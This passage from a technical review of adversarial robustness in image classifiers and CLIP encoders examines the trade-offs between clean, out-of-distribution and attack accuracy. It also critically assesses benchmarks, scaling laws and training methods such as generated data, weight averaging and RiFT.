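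Adaptive smoothing, a method designed to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, scores 1.3 points lower than the corruption-trained model on clean accuracy and 4.5 points lower on OOD accuracy, but more than 68 points higher on robust accuracy. Any real limit on combining the three scores must allow for these results.

### Linear trends and a predicted ceiling

Adversarially trained models lose much of their robustness on images from a shifted distribution. On shifted CIFAR-10 data, average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for models trained against l-infinity attacks and by 20 points for those trained against l2 attacks. On ImageNet it fell by 27 points. Losses were far larger under some shifts than others, with the l-infinity models for CIFAR-10 losing an average of 30 points in fog, 32 under reduced contrast and 38 on the shrunken artistic images.

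The losses were also predictable. For most shifts, a straight line relating robust accuracy on ordinary test pictures to robust accuracy on shifted ones explained over 90% of the variation between models. With robust accuracy $R$ in percent, the lines for the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10 were

$$\text{natural shifts: } 0.64R-6.3\qquad\qquad\text{corruptions: } 0.79R-4.2$$

Li and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary pictures ($R=100$). The lines predict robust accuracy of about 58% under natural shifts and 75% under corruptions. The average, 66%, is the predicted upper limit on robust accuracy under dataset shift. The corresponding limits are 71% for l2 models on CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. Progress on ordinary pictures carries over especially poorly to foggy ImageNet pictures, where a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary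 pictures comes with a gain of only about one point.

They also report that the most robust models lose the most points under shift. This follows from a slope below 1 and does not mean better models are more fragile. The leading CIFAR-10 model loses 26 points of robust accuracy on shifted data and keeps 63% of it. A much weaker model in the same ranking, with 43.3% robust accuracy, loses 18 points and keeps 59%.

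Accuracy without an attack followed separate linear trends, with higher predicted limits. On CIFAR-10, a model's clean accuracy did not usefully predict its robust accuracy on shifted data, nor did its robust accuracy usefully predict its OOD accuracy. The relation was weak on ImageNet. A designer therefore cannot infer one kind of accuracy from the other.

The six unseen attacks alter pictures from the ordinary test set in ways not used in training. For l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, one attack uses a larger budget of 12/255, another uses the l2 norm, and the remaining four change colours, warp the picture or limit the perturbation by an estimate of how different the picture would look to a person. The predicted ceilings on the average over all six attacks are 52% for l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, 35% for l2 models and 52% for ImageNet.

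These ceilings are less reliable. Robustness to the larger budget and to the other norm rose steadily with ordinary robust accuracy, but robustness to warping was almost unrelated to it, so a line fitted to the warping results predicts little. The average includes these results along with the others.

On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding also beat the predicted average by 16 points, MMA training by 11 and adaptive smoothing by 9. Li and colleagues consider these methods promising, but the results call for some caution because unusual outputs can defeat an attack without making a model more stable. For norm-bounded perturbations, they checked their main attack against AutoAttack and found an average gap of only 0.16 points. AutoAttack has no version for colour changes or warps, so a failed attack is harder to notice in those cases.

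### What raised the scores, and what only moved a model off the line

Among the benchmark's comparisons that vary one ingredient at a time, extra training images gave the clearest gains. A large network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 85.3% clean accuracy, 67.0% OOD accuracy and 57.2% robust accuracy. With additional real images, the same architecture reached 91.1%, 73.2% and 66.0%, and its robust accuracy on shifted data rose from 35.9% to 42.6%. All the scores rose together, as one would expect if limited data caused part of the conflict. But nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy on shifted data followed the existing line, since effective robustness changed by less than half a point. Artificially generated images gave slightly higher robust accuracy than real ones, but lower clean accuracy.

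A larger network helped less. Enlarging one CIFAR-10 architecture from 36 million to 415 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5% and robust accuracy from 60.9% to 64.8%. Robust accuracy on shifted data rose from 38.5% to 41.4%.

Results for variation regularisation show why effective robustness is a poor goal by itself. Compared with standard adversarial training, the method raised effective robustness under dataset shift from −0.6 to 1.5 points, but robust accuracy on the shifted data was almost the same (31.8% against 31.6%). Clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 72.7%, and OOD accuracy from 68.1% to 56.1%. Effective robustness rose mainly because the method has lower robust accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the fitted line predicts lower robust accuracy on shifted data.

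Models trained with AutoAugment, an advanced form of data augmentation, lost unusually large amounts of robust accuracy when noise was present. One published model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, the largest drop, compared with an average of 9. This weakness was not apparent from robust accuracy measured without noise. Other versions of the same method did not share it, so Li and colleagues suspect that something in that model's training run caused it.

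### Why a trend across models does not set a limit

Li and colleagues present the ceiling as a forecast for existing techniques, assuming the linear trend continues, and not as a bound on every possible function. The forecast also depends on the scale of the plot. Miller and colleagues fitted lines to probit-scaled accuracies, whereas OODRobustBench used raw percentages. On the probit scale, a rising line always reaches 100% on shifted data when the score on ordinary data reaches 100%, so there is no ceiling below 100%.

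The raw and probit scales can give nearly the same predictions over the range that real models cover. If a straight line is drawn on each scale through the leading CIFAR-10 model and the one with 43.3% robust accuracy, the two lines differ by less than one percentage point anywhere between those two models. For a future model with 99% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures, the raw line predicts 64% on shifted data and the probit line predicts 88%. No measured model is close enough to 99% to show which prediction is right.

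The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Most of the CIFAR-10 models were trained on the same 50,000 images, often with the same few methods. The researchers trained 20 architectures, each with 15 variations on four closely related forms of adversarial training. If all of these methods lead networks to similar features, the networks' scores will lie on a line even when other features would do better. An appendix to the benchmark supports this reading. As the researchers removed weaker models, most of them their own, the lines fitted worse for noise, fog, contrast and several other shifts. The remaining published models used more varied methods, and their scores were more scattered.

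Selecting models by their scores can also create an apparent tradeoff. Li and colleagues excluded models whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110 points. Under this rule, a model with 80% clean accuracy needs at least 30% robust accuracy to be included, while one with 65% needs at least 45%. Among the remaining models, low scores on one measure go with high scores on the other, even if the two were unrelated in the full collection. The rule sensibly removed models that had trained badly, but it makes any negative correlation between the two scores hard to interpret.

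The direction of a correlation depends on which models one compares. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight in TRADES, clean accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose. But between the 2019 TRADES model and the leading model in the table, four years later, clean accuracy rose by 8 points, OOD accuracy by 10 and robust accuracy by 18. Later researchers moved the whole frontier by using larger networks and more training images. Neither correlation is enough to determine the frontier's limit.

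On Camelyon17, the classifiers of Teney and colleagues show a clear conflict between clean and OOD accuracy, but the best published methods for that dataset beat all of them on both. Those methods use knowledge about the task that the training images don't contain. Teney and colleagues therefore claim only that the two scores can conflict for a given type of network, and they warn against reading their frontier as the best achievable.

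A collection of models can still show that a problem is widespread among current methods. For example, robust accuracy fell under distribution shift in models of many architectures and sizes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the fall is unlikely to be an accident of one group's training.

### Training-set size and pretrained networks

The very large datasets of recent years might have removed the conflict. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 published vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Despite the title, they used no gradient-based attacks and set no limit on how much an image could be changed. Their tests include random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the artistic images of ImageNet-R, so the results are closer to OOD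 accuracy than to robust accuracy.

The share of correctly classified pictures that a model misclassified once they were altered was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. In an equation that included both, ten times the data was associated with a rate only 0.46 points lower, and ten times the parameters with a rate 12.5 points lower. Over the full range of dataset sizes, accounting for model size shrinks the predicted reduction from more data from about 13 points to 2.

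The kind of data probably matters too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images without labels, had the lowest error rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images with captions, did nearly as well. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of selection, because the models also differ in training method and size. They also do not contradict the proofs that robust learning needs more examples, since those proofs concern worst-case perturbations and additional examples from the same distribution.

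*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined the common situation in which someone has few labelled images and adapts a network already trained on a large dataset. The study combined 40 pretrained networks, two losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, for 1,440 configurations. Training used l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The study tested each configuration on clean images, corrupted images and strong attacks (AutoAttack in the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms), giving 7,200 scores.

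The best configurations kept accuracy above 80% on all five tests for two of the six datasets, Caltech101 (photographs of objects) and a set of satellite images of land use. On these two datasets, current training methods already combine good clean accuracy with good accuracy under corruptions and three kinds of attack. But the best configuration averaged 66% over all six datasets, and the tests included no natural shifts.

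The study also reports an average correlation of 0.795 between the five scores for networks that had 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. It interprets a high value as a sign that robustness carries over from one kind of perturbation to another. But the average uses absolute values, so a strong negative correlation between two scores would raise it as much as a strong positive one. Only four of the ten pairs of scores involve clean accuracy, and three compare one attack with another. Because every configuration included some form of adversarial training, the correlation also cannot show whether such training reduced clean accuracy relative to ordinary training.

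TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training, especially for large networks. The best starting point was a large convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining. Networks with adversarial pretraining did better only when fine-tuning was short or limited to the final layer.

### CLIP encoders hardened against attacks

Many current systems use CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. Several groups have produced versions called robust CLIP by training the image encoder further against small perturbations. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including four ordinary CLIP encoders and six robust ones.

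The hardened encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP on two sets of unperturbed photographs. They correctly classified 34.17% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label. Ordinary CLIP was also weak in places, with 38.25% accuracy on animal pictures that the researchers generated from descriptions chosen to cause errors. SigLIP2, a later model family trained on different data with a different method, did best in nearly every test.

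Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a misleading label, because a sticker changes the pixels it covers by far more than any usual perturbation budget. Jia and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each model. For ordinary CLIP, the influence was concentrated on the written word. For robust CLIP, it was spread more evenly, but the model was still sensitive to the text. Adversarial training had made the encoder less sensitive to small changes without making it ignore a large, spurious feature. This fits the experiments on reliance on backgrounds.

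It is less certain how much of the loss is due to hardening. The two groups of encoders do not match one for one, and one of the ordinary encoders has a different architecture. Jia and colleagues are also inconsistent about clean accuracy. They call ImageNet accuracy comparable between the groups, but later state that hardened versions often lose accuracy on standard benchmarks. If clean accuracy fell, some loss on ImageNet-A would be expected from the usual trend. They did not attack the models with small perturbations, so the audit measures a drawback of hardening but not its intended benefit.

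### Evidence outside image classification

The inverse relation between clean and OOD accuracy also occurs in text, with a different type of network from those used to classify images. Teney and colleagues trained a small language model to classify abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, and tested it on papers from a different period. Across training methods, random seeds and epochs, models with higher accuracy on papers from the original period often had lower accuracy on papers from the other period.

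For text models, *Generalized but Not Robust?* (Gokhale et al., 2022) compared how different ways of modifying the training data affect OOD accuracy and adversarial robustness. Teney and colleagues re-examined the results and found that higher clean accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy on three tests of natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training data for this task contain many shortcuts, such as words that tend to appear with one answer. On question answering, where the distribution shift was milder, clean and OOD accuracy rose together.

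Robust accuracy is harder to compare across these fields. An attacker cannot change a word by a small numerical amount, so a text attack needs rules about which substitutions preserve meaning, and studies with different rules measure different things. Increasing model size also improves robust accuracy less reliably. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work on language models by Howe and colleagues (2025), in which larger models were not consistently more robust but gained more from training against attacks.

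## Training methods that try to raise all three scores

A training method that raises clean, OOD and robust accuracy together shows that earlier networks had not reached a limit. This is more direct evidence than a correlation across existing models, which cannot show how much better a new model could be. Few studies of such methods report all three scores, and a method that improves two may have an unreported loss on the third.

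### Generated images and longer training

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues suggests that a shortage of training examples lowers robust accuracy. If so, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are an obvious bottleneck. Since 2021, researchers have added artificial images to them. A generative model learns from the training set to produce new images in the same ten classes, and adversarial training then uses both the real and the artificial images. RobustBench lists several versions of one architecture, the WideResNet-70-16, trained this way.

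| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra real pictures (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated pictures (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated pictures (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Going from 1 million pictures to 100 million added about two points of robust accuracy, and switching to a better generator with 50 million pictures added more than four points to both clean and robust accuracy. On OODRobustBench, OOD accuracy also rose, from 67.0% for the network in the top row to 76.0% for the one in the bottom row. Other details of training changed between these entries, so the pictures probably don't account for the whole difference.

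The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training set, and RobustBench lists these networks as using no extra data. The 50,000 pictures must therefore have been enough to learn a much better function than direct adversarial training had found, at least with the help of the assumptions about pictures built into a generator. This is evidence for the training claim, and it means that much of the apparent shortage of data was a failure to fully use the existing data.

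Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and with few exceptions each network saw each picture only once. The pictures came from seven generator settings of varying quality. To score quality they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test pictures:

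$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the $N$ term, and more pictures shrink the $D$ term. Only better pictures can reduce the last term, and they can't reduce it below $E$. The loss is the TRADES loss, which counts both errors on clean pictures and instability under attack.

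Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and number of pictures. For all but the lowest-quality pictures, the best $N$ grows as the 0.48 power of compute and the best $D$ as the 0.52 power. With a hundred times as much compute, the network should therefore be nine times as large and trained on eleven times as many pictures. For the worst generator, a simpler fit assigned most of the extra compute to network size, because more low-quality pictures did little to improve the network.

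By this standard the previous record holder, the 2023 network in the table, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a smaller network on more pictures, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy and 93.11% clean accuracy. A network trained entirely on generated pictures did about as well, with 71.7% and 93.27%. Their largest run used 500 million training samples, one in eight a real CIFAR-10 picture, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

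With perfect pictures and unlimited computing, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The largest run used a little over $10^{21}$, so this forecast extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. A formula with a constant term will also nearly always predict a plateau. A second formula that treats picture quality differently gave a similar constant (0.52 instead of 0.48), which is some reassurance, but both formulas describe one family of networks trained with one method, so they don't bound what other functions could do.

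The study compares clean and robust accuracy but leaves out OOD accuracy. If the best network follows the linear trends that OODRobustBench fitted to earlier models, its robust accuracy on distribution-shifted images would be about 47%.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

A plateau at 90% might be an artefact of the formula or reflect something about the pictures. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three researchers then labelled the originals.

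The average person gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures. If people were also right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one labeller with high confidence, still gave it the original label. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. The rest showed no clear object.

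That is 7% of the test set, which is more than earlier work at this budget would suggest, probably because the network was already quite robust. Changes that people can't see are enough to fool an ordinary network, but an attacker often has to alter what the picture shows to fool a robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an ImageNet study in which attacks made against robust networks were better at misleading people.

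The human error rate of 9.5% is a rough estimate. The labellers were three researchers who knew what the study was about. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The attack therefore did not cause three or four points of the 9.5%. The estimate could also be too low, because the perturbations were not designed to fool people, and ones that were might fool them more often.

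A network could exceed 90% robust accuracy, as the benchmark defines it, by keeping the label "horse" for a picture that has been altered to look like a dog. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of excessive stability in certified MNIST networks. Above roughly 90%, a higher score may therefore no longer mean a better classifier.

Invalid pictures explain only a small part of the network's failures, though. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between the two stays at about 17 points.

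### Later claims to the record

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for l-infinity attacks. The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, is nearly the same network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. MeanSparse has 75.28% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the added operation.

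In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues reported a similar result in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. Their system adds random noise to every pixel and then smooths the picture many times with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so preserves edges. An adversarially trained WideResNet then classifies the filtered picture. They argue that the two steps defeat different attacks, because noise makes it hard for the attacker to hit a thin region of errors, while filtering pulls the picture back from regions further away.

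Stalder and colleagues' best system reaches 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, which would be a record. But standard AutoAttack assumes a fixed function, and this system's output for the same image varies with the noise. Under a version suited to random defences, which averages gradients over many draws of the noise, accuracy falls to 73.00%. That is below 73.71%, and clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.12%. RobustBench excludes random classifiers. The researchers suspect that the filter hides useful gradients from some attacks, although they still found an improvement with an attack built to get around this.

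The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In Stalder and colleagues' own training runs, preprocessing raised the robust accuracy of a smaller WideResNet-28-10 under the stricter attack by 6.5 points, from 64.4% to 70.9%, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, RobustBench lists the same architecture, trained with the same number of generated images, at 67.31% robust and 92.44% clean accuracy. Compared with that network, preprocessing raises robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines fell short of published results and that they could not explain why. Their main comparison doesn't include OOD accuracy.

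### Averaging the weights of several networks

A much cheaper approach starts from finished networks. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two networks with the same architecture. A mixture of the two has weights

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B$$

with $\alpha$ usually between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals. This works only if corresponding weights do similar jobs in both networks, which researchers ensure by fine-tuning both from the same starting point, or by making one the starting point of the other. WiSE-FT, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues, mixes a pretrained network with its fine-tuned version in this way, to gain clean accuracy from fine-tuning without giving up OOD accuracy. It does not aim at robustness to attacks.

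Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, applied the idea to adversarially trained networks. They trained one network against l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned copies of it for l2 attacks, l1 attacks and ordinary accuracy. A "soup" is a weighted sum of these networks,

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

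where some of the $w_i$ may be negative. On ImageNet, moving the mixture from the robust copy towards the ordinary one raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy smoothly, so a designer could choose any balance without retraining. Averaging did not remove the conflict between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best soup withstood all three types of attack on 42.0% of pictures, against 47.2% for a network trained on the three types together.

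For distribution shift, they tried 460 mixtures of four vision transformers on 1,000 labelled images from each of eight versions of ImageNet, and chose the mixture with the best average. The table gives some of the results, along with those of AdvProp, which is described below.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
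| l-infinity adversarial | 76.9% | 64.8% | 12.4% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Best single soup | 82.5% | 72.0% | 34.3% | 53.8% | 66.8% |
| AdvProp | 83.4% | 73.2% | 34.8% | 53.0% | 70.4% |

The soup kept almost all the clean accuracy of ordinary training and did better on every shifted dataset shown, but the comparison omits its robust accuracy. Choosing the soup required labelled images from the shifted datasets, which the designer of a frozen predictor would not normally have. Croce and colleagues also picked a separate soup for each dataset. This gave better results on most of them, but no single function achieved all of those results.

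Adversarial training lowered accuracy on three of the shifted sets but raised it by eight points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and toys. On a further set, in which each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, the adversarially trained network recognised the shape 59.5% of the time, against 30.5% for ordinary training. The best soups for that set gave the ordinary network a weight of −0.4, which moved them away from it. Adversarial training can therefore help a great deal when texture is misleading but reduce accuracy under other shifts, and a single average of OOD accuracy would hide this difference.

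Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, report all three scores for one frozen network. Their method, RiFT, looks for a layer that contributes little to robustness and retrains it for clean accuracy. For each layer $i$ they calculate

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta_i\|\le 0.1\|\theta_i\|}\ \big[R(\theta+\Delta_i)-R(\theta)\big]$$

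where $R$ is the loss on attacked training pictures and $\Delta_i$ changes only that layer's weights. This is the most damage that a change of 10% to the layer could do. (In practice they keep the attacked pictures fixed while searching for the worst change, which gives an approximation.) The procedure is then as follows.

1. Choose the layer with the smallest value.
2. Fine-tune that layer on unaltered pictures for ten epochs, leaving the rest of the network as it was.
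3. Mix the old and new weights with the formula above, and keep the $\alpha$ that most improves clean accuracy while costing at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy depended much more on some layers than on others. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the most damaging change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while the most damaging change to another lowered it by 53. Retraining only the first of these layers raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 83.44% and accuracy on corrupted images from 73.56% to 75.69%, while robust accuracy stayed at 53.6%. Fine-tuning the whole network gave about the same clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by a point. Across three architectures and three datasets, retraining the less critical layer raised clean and OOD accuracy by about 1.7 points each on average.

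The OOD score covers only artificial corruptions, and the robust accuracy in the main comparison comes from a ten-step PGD attack. The researchers also selected their weights by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the results. The gain is smaller when the starting network is better. It was 0.5 points of clean accuracy for a large network on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 points for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES.

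RiFT shows that standard adversarial training stops a point or two short of the frontier, the best achievable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and leaves part of the network's capacity unused. Zhu and colleagues go too far in taking their results as a challenge to Tsipras and colleagues' argument that accurate and robust classifiers need different features. Even on the distribution Tsipras and colleagues used, a badly trained classifier could improve on both scores until it reached the frontier. After RiFT, the large network still had only 87.9% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for ordinary training.

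### Dividing the work during training

AdvProp trains a network on clean and attacked pictures together but gives each kind its own normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. The two kinds produce different statistics inside the network, and separate layers keep them from interfering with each other. Both kinds share all the other weights. After training, the designer discards the normalisation layers for attacked pictures.

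In the table above, AdvProp beats ordinary training on ImageNet and on all four shifted sets, by 0.8 to 6.8 points. Training on attacked pictures therefore need not lower clean or OOD accuracy, provided the network does not have to withstand attacks in use. The comparison does not include robust accuracy for AdvProp. The layers it discards might do better under attack, but a system could switch to them at the right moment only if it had a signal that an attack was under way, as in networks that receive the threat level at test time.

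Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, divide the work between whole networks and merge them into one. One learner trains on clean pictures and another, with the same architecture, on attacked ones. A third can train on attacks in another norm. After every step, a global network moves slightly towards a weighted average of the learners:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{attacked}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

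For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the learners train independently. After that, each one restarts from the global network's weights every five epochs, which keeps their weights close enough for averaging to work. Each learner can have its own learning rate and optimiser. Only the global network is deployed.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
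|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 84.3% | 75.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Generalist++, two learners | 89.1% | 77.7% | 46.1% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Standard adversarial | 87.3% | 74.8% | 46.1% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Generalist++, two learners | 91.0% | 79.3% | 52.9% |

All three scores rise by more than they do with RiFT. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 in robust accuracy. But the study tested shifted data only for the two CIFAR datasets, using only artificial corruptions and similar disturbances.

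The baseline is weak, however. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained without generated images at 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. Compared with that network, Generalist++ gains 3.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 6.4 points of robust accuracy, which is a different trade-off but not clearly a better one. The global network is also a running average of weights over time, which by itself tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy. The main comparison does not separate this effect from that of dividing the work among learners. Wang and colleagues prove that lower errors for the individual learners tighten a bound on the global network's error, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

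Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS, two systems near the top of RobustBench, each combine the outputs of two separate networks, an accurate ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16. Adaptive smoothing reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. MixedNUTS has 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the leading network but 4 points less robust accuracy, so near the top of the leaderboard, gaining clean accuracy still means losing a larger amount of robust accuracy.

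### Adversarial training of CLIP

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Adversarial training on that scale takes a great deal of computation, so the most common methods fine-tune the pretrained image encoder on ImageNet. TeCoA trains the encoder to match adversarial images to the sentence for their correct class. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give an adversarial image the same representation that the original CLIP gave the clean one.

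In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with Delta-CLIP, a model they trained against attacks from the start. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet; average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet; and accuracy on ImageNet under l-infinity attacks of 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of four natural shifts | ImageNet under attack |
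|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (L/14) | 75.5% | 74.3% | not reported |
| CLIP (L/14, larger pictures) | 76.6% | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, training budget 2/255 | 80.1% | 57.7% | 35.7% |
| FARE, training budget 2/255 | 74.5% | 61.7% | 17.4% |
| TeCoA, training budget 4/255 | 74.9% | 49.5% | 42.5% |
| FARE, training budget 4/255 | 70.8% | 52.5% | 35.4% |
| Delta-CLIP | 74.8% | 66.9% | 60.0% |

With the larger budget, TeCoA gained 42.5 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, but its average accuracy over the four shifted sets fell by 25 points. Clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet alone would not reveal this loss. The drop on ImageNet-A was from 70.8% to 19.8%, and Jia and colleagues also found a weakness on that set when they audited robust CLIP models.

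The attacks may not have caused all of this damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also reduce a pretrained network's OOD accuracy, the problem WiSE-FT addresses. TeCoA's 80.1% on ImageNet with the smaller budget suggests that it benefited from training on ImageNet's labels, which may have lowered its accuracy on other datasets. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on the same images without attacks would separate the two causes, but the comparison doesn't include one.

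Delta-CLIP avoids the narrow dataset. For a batch of pictures $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, its training loss includes the term

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(s(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $s$ measures how well a picture matches a caption and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The attacker tries to make each picture match somebody else's caption, and the encoder learns to prefer the right one. To save computing, most of the training used small pictures and attacks of only two steps. Later stages used larger pictures and up to four steps, and the final one doubled the budget to 8/255. In all, the model processed almost 6 billion samples.

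Its accuracy under attack is 17.5 points higher than that of the best fine-tuned model, and its OOD accuracy is also higher than that of the fine-tuned models. When attacked on shifted data, it keeps 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 42.9% on ObjectNet, while no fine-tuned model exceeds 42% and 14% respectively. It does worse on satellite images, where its accuracy is 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for CLIP, and falls to 5.0% under attack.

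Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the training data, since fine-tuning on ImageNet alone seems to cause overfitting. This is plausible, but Delta-CLIP is also a larger model with larger input images and different captions. The result shows that one frozen network can combine these scores, but it is hard to tell how much clean and OOD accuracy is lost by training on attacks without comparing Delta-CLIP to a model of the same size trained on the same data without attacks.

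In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated where the damage arises in fine-tuned CLIP models. They replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one after another with those of a FARE model, starting at the input. On photographs in 256 classes, replacing the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and then replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing later layers added little. On a flower dataset that FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

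The new first layer favours low frequencies, as do the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Yin and colleagues studied. The attention block's output had come to depend very little on its input. The output for a random photograph had a similarity of 0.95 to the output for a blank white picture, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

Nie and colleagues then imitated these two changes and left all other weights unchanged. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the picture slightly and replaces some or all of the attention block's output with a fixed pattern. In the best version, they learned this pattern from 2,000 attacked pictures. Over 16 datasets, it averaged 67.0% clean accuracy and 57.2% under attack, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE and 69.8% and 0% for ordinary CLIP.

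The reported accuracies under attack are hard to believe. FARE loses only 3.4 points in this study to an attack of size 4/255. In the Delta-CLIP tests, which used nine of the same 16 datasets and the same attack size, FARE's average accuracy fell from 56.6% to 23.8%. Nie and colleagues probably used much weaker attacks. If so, their results overstate the robustness of R-Adapt and perhaps also the importance of the early layers. The finding that replacing deep layers lowers clean accuracy is more reliable, because it does not depend on the attack. The 16 datasets test how well CLIP transfers to new tasks with new classes, and the study does not report OOD accuracy for the same classes under changed conditions.

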